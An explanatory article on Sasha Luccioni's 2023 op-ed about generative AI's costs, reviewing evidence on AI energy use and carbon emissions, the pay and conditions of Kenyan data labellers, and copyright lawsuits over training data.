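# Sasha Luccioni's 2023 Ars Technica op-ed on the human and environmental costs of generative AI

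## What did Luccioni argue in April 2023, and what prompted it?

Sasha Luccioni is a computer scientist who studies the environmental and social costs of artificial intelligence. In April 2023, the technology site Ars Technica published her op-ed *The Mounting Human and Environmental Costs of Generative AI*. She was then climate lead at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT about five months earlier, and other companies were hurrying to put the same kind of model into their own products. This account relies on reporting about the op-ed, mainly Marketplace's *AI’s carbon footprint is growing. Is it worth it?* (2023), rather than on the op-ed itself. Marketplace, an American business news programme, published its summary on 20 April alongside an interview with Luccioni.

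Luccioni worked for an AI company, Hugging Face, when she wrote the op-ed, and she wanted more machine learning in some fields. She had left a job as an AI researcher at Morgan Stanley in 2019 because she was unsure how to explain and justify the technology's emissions and water use, according to Trellis' *The computer scientist demystifying AI and sustainability*, and she joined Hugging Face about two years later. The OECD's profile, *Sasha Luccioni*, lists her as a founding member of Climate Change AI, an organisation that promotes machine learning as a tool against climate change. She also helped develop CodeCarbon, an open-source program that estimates the carbon emissions from training and running machine-learning models, according to Maui News' *RISE Maui speaker examines costs of AI* (2026).

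### Bigger models in more places

Luccioni wrote that large language models had used more energy with each generation. Marketplace reports her figures for their size. The largest in 2018 had around 100 million parameters, and Google's PaLM, in 2023, had more than 500 billion.

A large language model is trained to predict and produce language. Training sets the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Computers repeat this across an enormous body of writing. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A developer pays for training once for each version of a model, but inference costs something every time someone types a question.

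Larger models take more computation to train and to run. As a rule of thumb, a language model that uses all its parameters performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each fragment of text it produces. A model with 100 million parameters therefore needs about 200 million operations per fragment, and one with 500 billion needs about a trillion. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each fragment of training text. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so the computation needed for training grows faster than the parameter count.

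Luccioni's figures show a 5,000-fold increase in parameter count. Her starting point is a little low. Google's BERT, released in October 2018, came in a version with 340 million parameters, and measured from there the increase is about 1,500-fold. Parameter count is a rougher guide to a model's energy use than to the amount of arithmetic it does. Newer chips do more operations per unit of electricity, and many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one fragment of text, so a model 5,000 times larger need not draw 5,000 times the power.

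By the spring of 2023, outsiders were also losing access to details about AI models. OpenAI had not disclosed how many parameters its newest model, GPT-4, had. Marketplace reported that the number could be anywhere from hundreds of billions to trillions, and repeated Luccioni's remark to Bloomberg that the model could be "three raccoons in a trench coat". She later told Business Insider that companies had sharply cut what they shared about their models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Luccioni's work was estimating emissions, so the secrecy was a practical obstacle for her as well as a matter of principle.

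ChatGPT drew a million sign-ups in five days and passed 100 million weekly users within a year, according to 문 (2026), in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, a report for the South Korean news site iNews24. Public debate that spring was largely about where such systems might lead, and an open letter in March had called for a pause in training the most powerful ones. Luccioni told Marketplace she was worried that people wanted to plug the technology into everything.

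### The cost-benefit argument

In the interview, she starts with the physical resources that computing uses. Training a new model takes millions of hours of computer time, counted across all the machines (a thousand chips running for a thousand hours make a million). The electricity comes from gas, oil or coal, or in better cases from hydropower. Making the chips, called graphics processing units or GPUs, uses rare metals and a lot of water, and cooling the servers constantly uses more water. She thought people overlook all this because AI has no body and the server is somewhere else.

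Luccioni has since been more exact about cooling. She explained to Goldman (2026), in *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*, that evaporative systems lose water that operators must keep replacing, while closed loops reuse the water but need extra energy to chill it. A data centre that advertises low water use may therefore be using more electricity.

Luccioni's next point was about substitution, with web search as her example. Search engines already used AI in 2023, and she thought their smaller, more efficient models did a pretty good job. Companies were replacing these with large language models to get what she called "ostensibly the same result". She could not imagine search results becoming a thousand times better, even though the models would be a thousand times bigger.

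She concluded from this that nobody was weighing costs against benefits. In her example, companies wanted to announce that a product ran on GPT but did not add that the change would quadruple their energy consumption. The thousandfold figure refers to the size of a model and the fourfold figure to a company's energy use, and she offered both as illustrations, not measurements.

Taken literally, the thousandfold comparison also sets the wrong test. Switching to a larger model is worthwhile when the added benefit exceeds the added cost, whatever the ratio between the two models' costs. Suppose a conventional search does a thousandth of a cent's worth of damage and a chatbot's answer does a cent's worth. If the chatbot's answer saves half a minute that the user values at five cents, the switch is worth making. If the answer is no better than the old one, the extra cent is wasted. Luccioni's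 argument holds if the second case is common, and in 2023 she had some reason to think it was, since companies were adding chatbots to products before anyone had shown that users gained from them.

Scientific American suggested at the time that chatbots could offset some of the extra energy they use for search, because a direct answer could get users to the information sooner than a page of links, provided the answer was accurate. But the same article noted that ChatGPT's training data then stopped in 2021, and that keeping such a model current would mean repeating some of the training, which would use more energy.

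Luccioni did not want AI research to stop. She told Marketplace that she was not against innovation, and that she saw stating both the financial cost and the "planetary and human costs" as a basic part of research. If the benefits outweighed those costs, she thought people should use the AI. Her example was monitoring deforestation. Software can compare satellite images of the Amazon around the clock, detect where trees have gone and alert rangers, who then investigate on the ground. This was on a long list of climate uses compiled by Climate Change AI. She rated chatbots lower. She found them "cool" but not "groundbreakingly useful in society", and thought people were too impressed by their skill at imitating human language.

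### How useful have chatbots become?

That last judgement was fair comment on the chatbots of early 2023, but it does not hold for the systems of late 2026. Luccioni herself had qualified it by September 2023, when the Canadian research organisation CIFAR published one of her papers on the environmental impact of language models. In CIFAR's *Generative AI doesn't have to generate climate disaster* (2023), she said she was "truly excited" about the advances these models might bring to science and society, but urged people not to let enthusiasm distract them from the need to cut the models' climate impact. She was excited about what the models might become, so this does not contradict her doubts about the chatbots of the time.

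ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paid subscriptions (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The substitution that Luccioni described in search has also happened on a large scale. Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, said it handles roughly a fifth as many search-like queries as Google (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two, so the fraction is only a rough one (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*). Even a much smaller share would count against the phrase "the same result", because conventional search is free and easy to reach, and people who use ChatGPT instead presumably prefer something about it.

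The abilities have changed more than the audience. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, assistants within ChatGPT that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects. On 2 December it extended them from a $100 monthly plan to a $20 one, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, watching several websites for flats within a budget, and rearranging shifts when volunteers' schedules clash. No search engine did any of this in 2023, whatever the size of its model. For such tasks, the alternative to using an assistant is now a person doing the job, or the job going undone, rather than another way of getting the same answer.

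It is harder to say how much of this counts as usefulness "in society", in Luccioni's phrase. A $20 monthly subscription is decent evidence that the subscriber gets at least that much value, although the 100 million includes business plans, where an employer pays. Free use is weaker evidence, because the user bears none of the energy cost and will switch for the smallest gain. Some of the advertised benefits are also transfers. In another of OpenAI's examples, the assistant notices that the price of a television the user bought has since dropped by $300, and starts a refund claim under the shop's price-match policy. The buyer gains $300 at the shop's expense, so the net gain is only a little saved effort.

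Greater usefulness increases the benefits in Luccioni's calculation, in some places greatly, but people still need to know which model to use for which task, and that choice accounts for most of the avoidable energy use. The best current figures come from Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory firm that Luccioni launched in May 2026 with Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly head of AI sustainability at Salesforce. In September the firm published CLEER, a method for estimating the energy use of models whose makers disclose little. It ran more than 2,400 tests on over 20 open models, ranging from 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and used the results to estimate the energy use of closed models such as GPT and Claude. For the same task, the choice of model changed energy use by a factor of more than 30. With the same model, a typical agentic session, in which the model carries out a task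 in many steps, used 27 times the energy of a typical chat.

These are estimates, and the firm sells advice on choosing models, so it benefits if the choice appears to matter. But the figures for open models are direct measurements, and the factors would still be large even with considerable error. The second factor is especially relevant to the argument from usefulness, because the abilities that have done most to make Luccioni's scepticism outdated also use the most energy per session.

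Companies now consider how much computing power their models use, because they pay for it. Fry described the features behind Dots as "compute-heavy", and Forlini reports that in November OpenAI began routing their tasks to models that need less computing power than its top model. OpenAI says one newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks. This is close to what Luccioni asked for in 2023, though the motive is to save money. But price is only a rough guide to energy use. In about one in five of Sustainable AI Group's head-to-head comparisons, the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy use, and no price list includes the damage from the emissions.

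Luccioni's advice has changed little. She told Goldman that organisations should first decide what they need AI to do, then pick the simplest and most efficient system that can do it, often a small specialised model running on their own machines. She told Trellis that massive general-purpose models are "really not the way to do it", and said she was hopeful about using AI to improve batteries and monitor wildlife. She underrates general-purpose models. An assistant that has to read a bill, search for a better tariff and write to the provider needs broad ability, and a set of narrow tools would not obviously use less energy to do the same job. Her advice is plainly right for narrow, repetitive tasks, such as discarding the empty frames from a trail camera.

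She also conceded to Goldman that efficiency may not be enough while total demand for computing keeps rising. Greater efficiency encourages more use, which can cancel out the savings on each request. Sources disagree about whether the total impact is large. The Energy Mix's *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution* (2026) describes Harvard research which found that the 400 largest American data centres emitted more in a year than Denmark, even before the AI boom was fully under way. Sandle (2026), in *AI’s climate cost may be smaller than we think*, argues that AI's share of all emissions may be far smaller than many commentators assume. Speaking on Maui in August 2026, Luccioni said of AI's global impact, "We just don't know."

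## How well does the evidence support the energy and carbon claims?

Luccioni's "We just don't know" referred to AI's total impact. The emissions from training a single model are much easier to calculate if the developer discloses how much electricity the training used and where. The calculation multiplies that electricity by the carbon intensity of the local grid, which is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour (kWh). The result is in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2eq), a unit that puts methane and other greenhouse gases on the same scale as carbon dioxide.

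Her best-documented example is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. More than a thousand researchers took part in BigScience, the year-long project that produced it, and they trained it on a public supercomputer in France. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, put the electricity for the final training run at 433,196 kWh and the carbon intensity at 57 grams per kWh:

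433,196 kWh × 57 g/kWh ≈ 24.7 tonnes of CO2eq

On a grid that emits 429 grams per kWh, the figure used for OpenAI's GPT-3, the same training would have produced about 186 tonnes.

GPT-3 is almost exactly the same size as BLOOM, but training it emitted about 20 times as much carbon. It used 1,287 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity, roughly three times as much as BLOOM, and that electricity was 7.5 times as carbon-intensive. (These ratios multiply to 22 rather than 20 because the twentyfold comparison leaves data-centre overhead out of GPT-3's emissions, while the energy figure seems to include it.) Most of the gap therefore comes from France's largely nuclear grid, which powered BLOOM's training, and a smaller part from anything the BLOOM team did differently.

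Meta's OPT, another model of the same size, used a quarter less electricity than BLOOM but emitted more carbon, 70 tonnes. *LLaMA* (2023) applies the American average of 385 grams per kWh to all such models so that they can be compared fairly. At that intensity, BLOOM's electricity comes to about 167 tonnes and OPT's to about 125, which reverses the order. Tonnes of carbon are therefore a poor test of Luccioni's claim that each generation of models used more energy.

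### What belongs in a model's footprint

Most earlier estimates counted only the electricity that the chips used during training. Luccioni and colleagues released a first version of the BLOOM study in November 2022, five months before the op-ed, and it also covered the manufacture of the equipment and the model's use.

To estimate the GPUs' energy use, the team multiplied 1,082,990 hours of GPU time by 400 watts, the chip's maximum rated power, because they could not record the actual power throughout. This energy accounted for 24.69 tonnes of emissions. They also measured the cluster with the servers off, when the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kilowatts (kW). Leaving the servers on but idle added 64 kW, and training BLOOM added another 109 kW. Over the whole run, the 27 kW and 64 kW loads used 256,646 kWh, which added 14.6 tonnes. For embodied emissions, which come from making the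 equipment, the team assumed 2,500 kg for each server and 150 kg for each GPU, spread over six years of use. BLOOM's share was 11.2 tonnes, bringing the total to 50.5 tonnes.

That total is probably a little high for the things it covers. Drawing the measured 200 kW for the whole run would use about 564 MWh and emit 32 tonnes, compared with the 39 tonnes that the study counts for running and idle power. Rated power tends to overstate real use. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports a peak of 8.48 kW for a server rated at a maximum of 10.2 kW. But the total omits the manufacture of network switches and cooling equipment, for which the team had no figures. The 150 kg used for the GPUs was a lower bound, and Nvidia, their manufacturer, did not disclose their footprint.

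A larger omission from the 50.5 tonnes is the other training the researchers did while developing the final model, which Luccioni's team counted separately. The final run accounted for only 37% of the electricity that BigScience's chips used, and the whole project came to about 124 tonnes, including idle power and manufacturing. BLOOM's footprint can therefore be correctly given as 25, 50 or 124 tonnes, depending on what is counted.

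The team also measured BLOOM's energy use while it answered 230,768 requests from the public over about 18 days, running on 16 GPUs rented from Google. The machines used 914 kWh, or about 4 watt-hours (Wh) per request. Roughly three-quarters of that energy kept the model loaded and ready, whether or not anyone was using it. At 558 requests an hour, the machines were idle much of the time, and a busier service would have spread the same overhead over more requests. The 4 Wh figure is therefore a poor guide to ChatGPT's energy use, though it is fair for a lightly used research service.

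Even so, the test gives a rough idea of when using a model consumes more electricity than training it. At 4 Wh each, about 109 million requests would match BLOOM's final training run. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asked one question a week, they would pass that number within a day.

### The "five cars" figure

Journalists have often written that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars do over their lifetimes. The figure comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, in which Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated emissions of 626,155 lb of CO2eq (284 tonnes) for a neural architecture search and 126,000 lb for a car, including its fuel. A neural architecture search is an automated procedure that tries many model designs to find a better one. They estimated that this search took as much computation as training one large translation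 model more than 3,000 times. Their estimates for a single training run were 192 lb for that translation model and 1,438 lb for Google's BERT, which is about the same as one passenger's share of a flight across the United States.

The estimate for the search was much too high. Google had run the search on its own chips, whose power draw was not public, so Strubell and colleagues estimated its emissions on ordinary GPUs with average American electricity. David Patterson and other Google researchers later calculated that the real search, which used a small stand-in model on more efficient machines, had emitted about 3 tonnes.

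*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-authored, traces the number's spread to a tweet by one of the 2019 authors that showed the table. The tweet circulated widely, and MIT Technology Review and Forbes picked up the figure. Unlike the original readers, who were specialists, most later readers did not know that a search was rare and expensive.

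They add that emissions from training the largest models have since far exceeded the five-car estimate. Google reported about 1,248 tonnes for training its Gemma family of models, and Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, 40 times the disputed figure. The estimate is therefore far too low for a leading model now, although it was far too high for a typical model in 2019.

### How much energy does an answer use?

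*Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, November 2023) is the comparison that bears most directly on Luccioni's complaint about companies putting large models everywhere. The researchers ran 88 models on ten kinds of task, from sorting film reviews into positive and negative to generating pictures. They put 1,000 requests through each model for each dataset, repeated this ten times, and used the same type of chip throughout.

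Classifying a text used 0.002 Wh on average, generating a short text 0.047 Wh, and generating an image 2.9 Wh. The most energy-intensive image model used 11.5 Wh per image, about half a smartphone charge. An early version of the paper equated this with nearly a full charge, because the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate of the energy needed to charge a phone was lower then.

They also compared specialised models with general-purpose ones on the same tasks. When judging a text's sentiment, a small specialised model emitted 0.32 g of CO2eq per 1,000 requests, while BLOOMz-7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters, emitted 4.67 g. When picking an answer out of a passage, a task they considered close to web search, the smallest general models emitted a little over three times as much as a specialised one. The general models were more accurate on average at classification, so the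 extra energy was not always wasted.

These results support Luccioni's view that using a general model instead of a specialised one takes more energy. They also confirm that a model's size is only a rough guide to its energy use. Within the BLOOMz family, a twelvefold increase in parameters did not quite double the energy per request. The team sent requests one at a time, which uses more energy per request than handling many together, as busy commercial services do. But their text-generation task used less energy than a normal chatbot reply would, because it produced only ten new tokens (words or pieces of words).

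Luccioni and Gamazaychikov later turned the method into the AI Energy Score, a standard way of comparing how much energy models use on the same tasks. In the results Luccioni and colleagues list, the energy per request varies by a factor of 57,000, but that figure compares a tiny question-answering model with one of the largest text generators. The text generators alone range from 0.019 Wh for Google's Gemma 7B to 3.4 Wh for Cohere's Command-R Plus, a factor of about 180. The score includes only the energy that the GPUs use.

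The most widely seen estimate of ChatGPT's energy use was 3 Wh per query, or "ten times a Google search". It has a weak basis. In early 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection to OpenAI, said that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much in money as a search. A researcher then multiplied Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search by ten. Luccioni's team examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 repeated this estimate and only 5 called for caution.

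Companies have since given their own figures, which Adolf (2026) collects in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*. The table lists them alongside the research measurements.

| Model | Wh per request | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 test | 4.0 | Whole machine, mostly waiting for requests |
| BLOOMz-7B | 0.1 | One request at a time, short answers |
| Llama 3 70B, AI Energy Score | 1.7 | GPUs only |
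| ChatGPT, from OpenAI's Sam Altman | 0.34 | An "average" query, with no method given |
| Gemini, from Google | 0.24 | The median text prompt |
| GPT-4o, from the research group Epoch AI | 0.3 | An outside estimate for a typical query |

The last three estimates agree well enough that 3 Wh now looks about ten times too high for an ordinary text question. But Google's figure is a median, and a minority of very long requests could raise the average well above it. Altman did not say what an average query was or whether his number included cooling. Neither figure includes training or shows how much energy it takes to make a video or run an agent for an hour.

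Text queries also use too little energy to explain the industry's electricity use. Ten billion questions a day at 0.3 Wh would take about 1.1 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, and the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. The International Energy Agency calculates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. Luccioni's main example of a bad substitution in 2023 was using generative AI for search, which turns out to be a minor source of emissions.

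### Why the total keeps rising

Her more general claim, that models use more energy with each generation, has held up well for training. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) found enough information on 234 models in a database of notable AI models to estimate the energy, carbon and metal footprints of training them. All three footprints grew exponentially between 2013 and 2025. They estimate that training GPT-4 took 32.8 million kWh, about 25 times as much as GPT-3, and had a carbon footprint of around 15,000 tonnes, a fifth of it from making the hardware.

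Chips became much more efficient over the same period, but the training runs on the most efficient chips also used the most energy, because developers used the efficiency gains for bigger runs. The team also found that emissions would have risen even if the carbon intensity of electricity had fallen by 25% every year since 2019.

Morand and colleagues call this pattern consistent with a rebound effect, in which greater efficiency encourages more use. Their data cannot show that efficiency caused the growth, since competing companies might have built larger models anyway. Their measure of software efficiency, the computation spent on each parameter, is also doubtful. It shows a decline in efficiency whenever a developer trains a small model on more text, which is a common way to make a model that needs little computation to run. Individual estimates can be badly off, too. The method puts BLOOM's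 emissions at 220 tonnes because it assumed the wrong location and electricity supply. But an error of that size matters little to a trend that spans several orders of magnitude.

The same conflict between efficiency and growth appears in inference. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, a rate it calls unprecedented in the history of energy. Meanwhile, people have taken up video generation, reasoning models and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) similarly concludes that operational improvements in the American industry now go toward more capable models and no longer reduce energy use.

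Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their use rose by 17% that year, while global electricity demand rose by 3%. Consumption at centres devoted mainly to AI rose by 50%. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh by 2030, about 3% of world demand. These totals also include email, video streaming and ordinary business software, so AI uses only part of the electricity, but it accounts for much of the growth.

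### Small overall, large locally

The economists Juan Moreno-Cruz and Anthony Harding wrote the research behind Sandle's argument that AI's climate cost may be smaller than people think. In the University of Waterloo's *AI's energy usage is less than previously thought*, Moreno-Cruz says the effect could be "a big deal" near data centres, where electricity output and emissions might double in some places, but would go unnoticed at a larger scale. Giles (2025), in *AI Adoption in the U.S. Adds ~900,000 Tonnes of CO₂ Annually*, puts the increase at 0.02% of American emissions.

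Harding and Moreno-Cruz reached that number by looking at which jobs in each industry AI could partly do, then estimating how much more energy the economy would use as those industries became more productive, which is not what the university's headline suggests. Georgia Tech's *AI Increases Productivity, And That Comes With Energy Costs* (2025) quotes Harding on the importance of such effects "beyond just the demands of the technology itself". The electricity that data centres use to run AI is a separate and larger matter. The Harvard comparison of 400 American data centres with Denmark implies tens of millions of tonnes a year, against 900,000 in Harding and Moreno-Cruz's estimate, although those centres do much besides AI.

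Even the knock-on effect may be bigger than the two economists found, because they assumed that AI would create no new kinds of work and that industries would stay about the same size. The IEA estimates that the growth AI might bring could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035.

The IEA's own totals are a better basis for calling the effect small. It projects that data-centre emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2% of emissions from the world's electricity. On that evidence, AI is not a leading cause of climate change. Its rapid growth in emissions is still a problem, because meeting climate targets requires most sources to shrink. Developers who cannot get a grid connection soon enough are also building their own gas-fired plants on site. The IEA thinks these could supply data centres with 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States.

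Moreno-Cruz adds that AI can help to develop green technologies. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035, if companies and governments remove the obstacles to adopting them. Many of the industry's own claims have weaker support. Joshi (2026) checked prominent claims of climate benefits from AI for a campaign report, *The AI Climate Hoax*, and found that 36% cited no evidence. Most of the claims concerned older, specialised kinds of AI, which have little to do with the present boom in data centres. Luccioni's team also could find no published calculation behind the popular claim that AI could cut global emissions by up to 10%.

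There is less evidence on water use than on carbon emissions. The BLOOM study did not measure water use, and Morand's team left it out for lack of good recent data. Calma, in *Study: AI's Environmental Impact Reaches New Highs in 2025*, reports an estimate that AI used as much water in 2025 as people worldwide drink from bottles, which is a tiny fraction of the water people use. Whether a data centre's water use does harm depends mainly on how scarce water is locally, which a global total does not show.

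Better estimates would need information that companies have become less willing to give. Luccioni and colleagues checked 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. Developers directly reported energy use or emissions for 10% of the models released in 2022, the highest share of any year, but such reporting fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. In May 2025, 84% of usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, went to models whose makers had disclosed nothing that could be used to estimate their environmental impact. Luccioni's team argue that withholding this information hurts the companies too, because overestimates like the 3 Wh figure spread when people have no official number to check them against.

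## What are the human costs, in data labour and in creative work?

According to Marketplace, Luccioni's op-ed dealt with human as well as environmental costs, but the Marketplace summary gives no detail on labour or copyright. Journalists and courts have documented both independently of her. As with energy, companies disclose little. OpenAI, for instance, does not name the outsourcing firms it uses.

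### What annotators do

Data annotation is the human work of labelling, ranking or filtering the material that developers use to train AI. Chatbots need it because a model that learns only to predict text will imitate whatever people have written, good or bad. To make a chatbot helpful, developers pay people to write sample answers and to pick the better of two chatbot answers. A separate model learns to predict those choices, and developers adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with that model.

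Annotators also help to keep out harmful text. GPT-3 had learned from hundreds of billions of words from the internet, and it was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation published three months before the op-ed, reports that hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean that text by hand. OpenAI instead trained a detector on examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse that workers had labelled, then built it into ChatGPT to catch such material before users saw it.

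From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of example passages to Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India. Some described child sexual abuse, murder or torture in graphic detail. About three dozen people in Kenya read and labelled them. Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers, all of whom described lasting mental harm. One had recurring visions after reading an account of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child.

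Sama disputed much of this. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which leaves two to four minutes for each, and some passages ran to more than 1,000 words. Sama said the number was 70. The workers said counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful, but Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan workers had contributed to the detector. It said it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood workers could refuse any task without penalty.

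The two sides were closer on pay. Perrigo found that workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 but didn't say which jobs paid near the top. Even Sama's lowest figure is below $1.52, then the minimum hourly wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, although the labellers' figures are after tax.

Better pay would have cost OpenAI very little. It paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. OpenAI valued the contracts at about $150,000 in total, which comes to about 12,000 hours of work at that rate. Another $2 an hour would have more than doubled most labellers' wages and added about $24,000 to the bill. OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion when the article appeared.

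The workers' accounts are a strong argument for higher pay, lower quotas and proper counselling, but a weaker one for ending the work, because many lost income when it stopped. In February 2022 Sama began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI in a separate pilot project. It delivered 1,400 images, some of which a billing document listed as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had asked for illegal categories only after the work began. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication, that it had never wanted such images and that it had not opened them. Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects without their monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit material, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work was "a way to provide for our families".

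Perrigo's earlier investigation of Sama's Facebook moderators led to a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and a successful vote to form a union, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Those workers were removing social network posts rather than training a chatbot, but the material and the employer were similar. Neither investigation indicates what the average annotator earns in 2026. Developers now also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers, at far higher rates, to judge answers in their own fields.

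### How creative work gets into training data

Programs called crawlers follow links across the web and download the pages they find. Developers strip out menus and duplicates and train language models on the remaining text. Image generators are trained on pictures paired with captions. The people who compile these datasets collect the captions and the pictures' web addresses, and developers then download the pictures. Some developers also wanted books. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, downloaded millions of pirated copies from two collections, LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror.

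The copying raises three separate questions: whether creators consented, whether it was lawful, and whether anyone should pay them. The law may allow copying that an author would have refused, and a company may pay for work it copied without permission.

AI developers did not ask permission from most of the people whose work they scraped. A search tool called "Have I Been Trained?" let artists look for their pictures in training data, but only after the pictures had been taken. Many AI companies favour an opt-out, under which they may use a work unless its owner objects. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, calls this unworkable in *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025*. An opt-out does put the effort on creators, who have to know about each developer, and it does little about models already trained on their work. The alternative is an opt-in, which requires permission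 first. Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the music generator Udio in October 2025 and licensed its catalogue for a new service, reportedly on terms that let each artist decide whether to take part.

### Is the copying lawful?

Lawsuits over image generators were already under way when Luccioni wrote. In January 2023, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists filed suit in California against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and against Midjourney and DeviantArt. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London that month and in the United States in February.

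The artists' case was still open in August 2026. That month, *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026), published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, counted 138 American suits against AI companies. A year earlier, the same publisher's running list had 47.

Getty lost its copyright claim in the High Court in November 2025. It had dropped its complaint about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain, and argued instead that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge disagreed, because the model does not store the photographs. Getty has taken that point to the Court of Appeal, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* explains. The High Court did not have to decide whether training a model in Britain on unlicensed work would be lawful.

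American cases mostly depend on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Copying that serves a new purpose counts as "transformative", which favours the copier. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works and do not reproduce them (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers suing them say the companies copied works without a licence to make products that compete with the publishers' own.

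Anthropic and music publishers disagree over the use of song lyrics to train Claude. Anthropic says it trained Claude on the lyrics along with billions of other works, and that users, not the company, cause Claude to produce any lyrics (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026)). The publishers reply that if Anthropic has no particular need for their lyrics, it has no good reason to copy them, and that Claude's lyric outputs show why it copied them (PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026)).

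The reply about need is clever but too broad. Every owner could make it, because a developer could do without almost any single work but not without all of them. The publishers have a stronger argument about the outputs. A user can get a song's words out of a model only if the model has learned them, and the company is better placed than the user to block them. The judge has also found the case difficult. On 21 October 2026 she suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

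Two judges in the same California court had already disagreed about market harm. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not. He compared the authors' fear of competition to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival books. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because a model can produce competing books on a scale that no class of children could. He thought training on protected work without permission would usually be unlawful, but ruled for Meta because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes the result to "poor lawyering".

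Chhabria's argument is stronger, because the number of competing works affects an author's income, however closely a model's training resembles one reader's learning. But he was also right to ask for evidence, since a large number of machine-written books would not necessarily reduce the sales of any particular human-written one.

The first American appeal ruling on AI training, on 29 September 2026, went against the developer. Ross Intelligence had used headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for the research service Westlaw, to train a rival search tool. The court called this "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). The court gave little weight to Ross's argument that it used the headnotes only in training and did not show them to customers.

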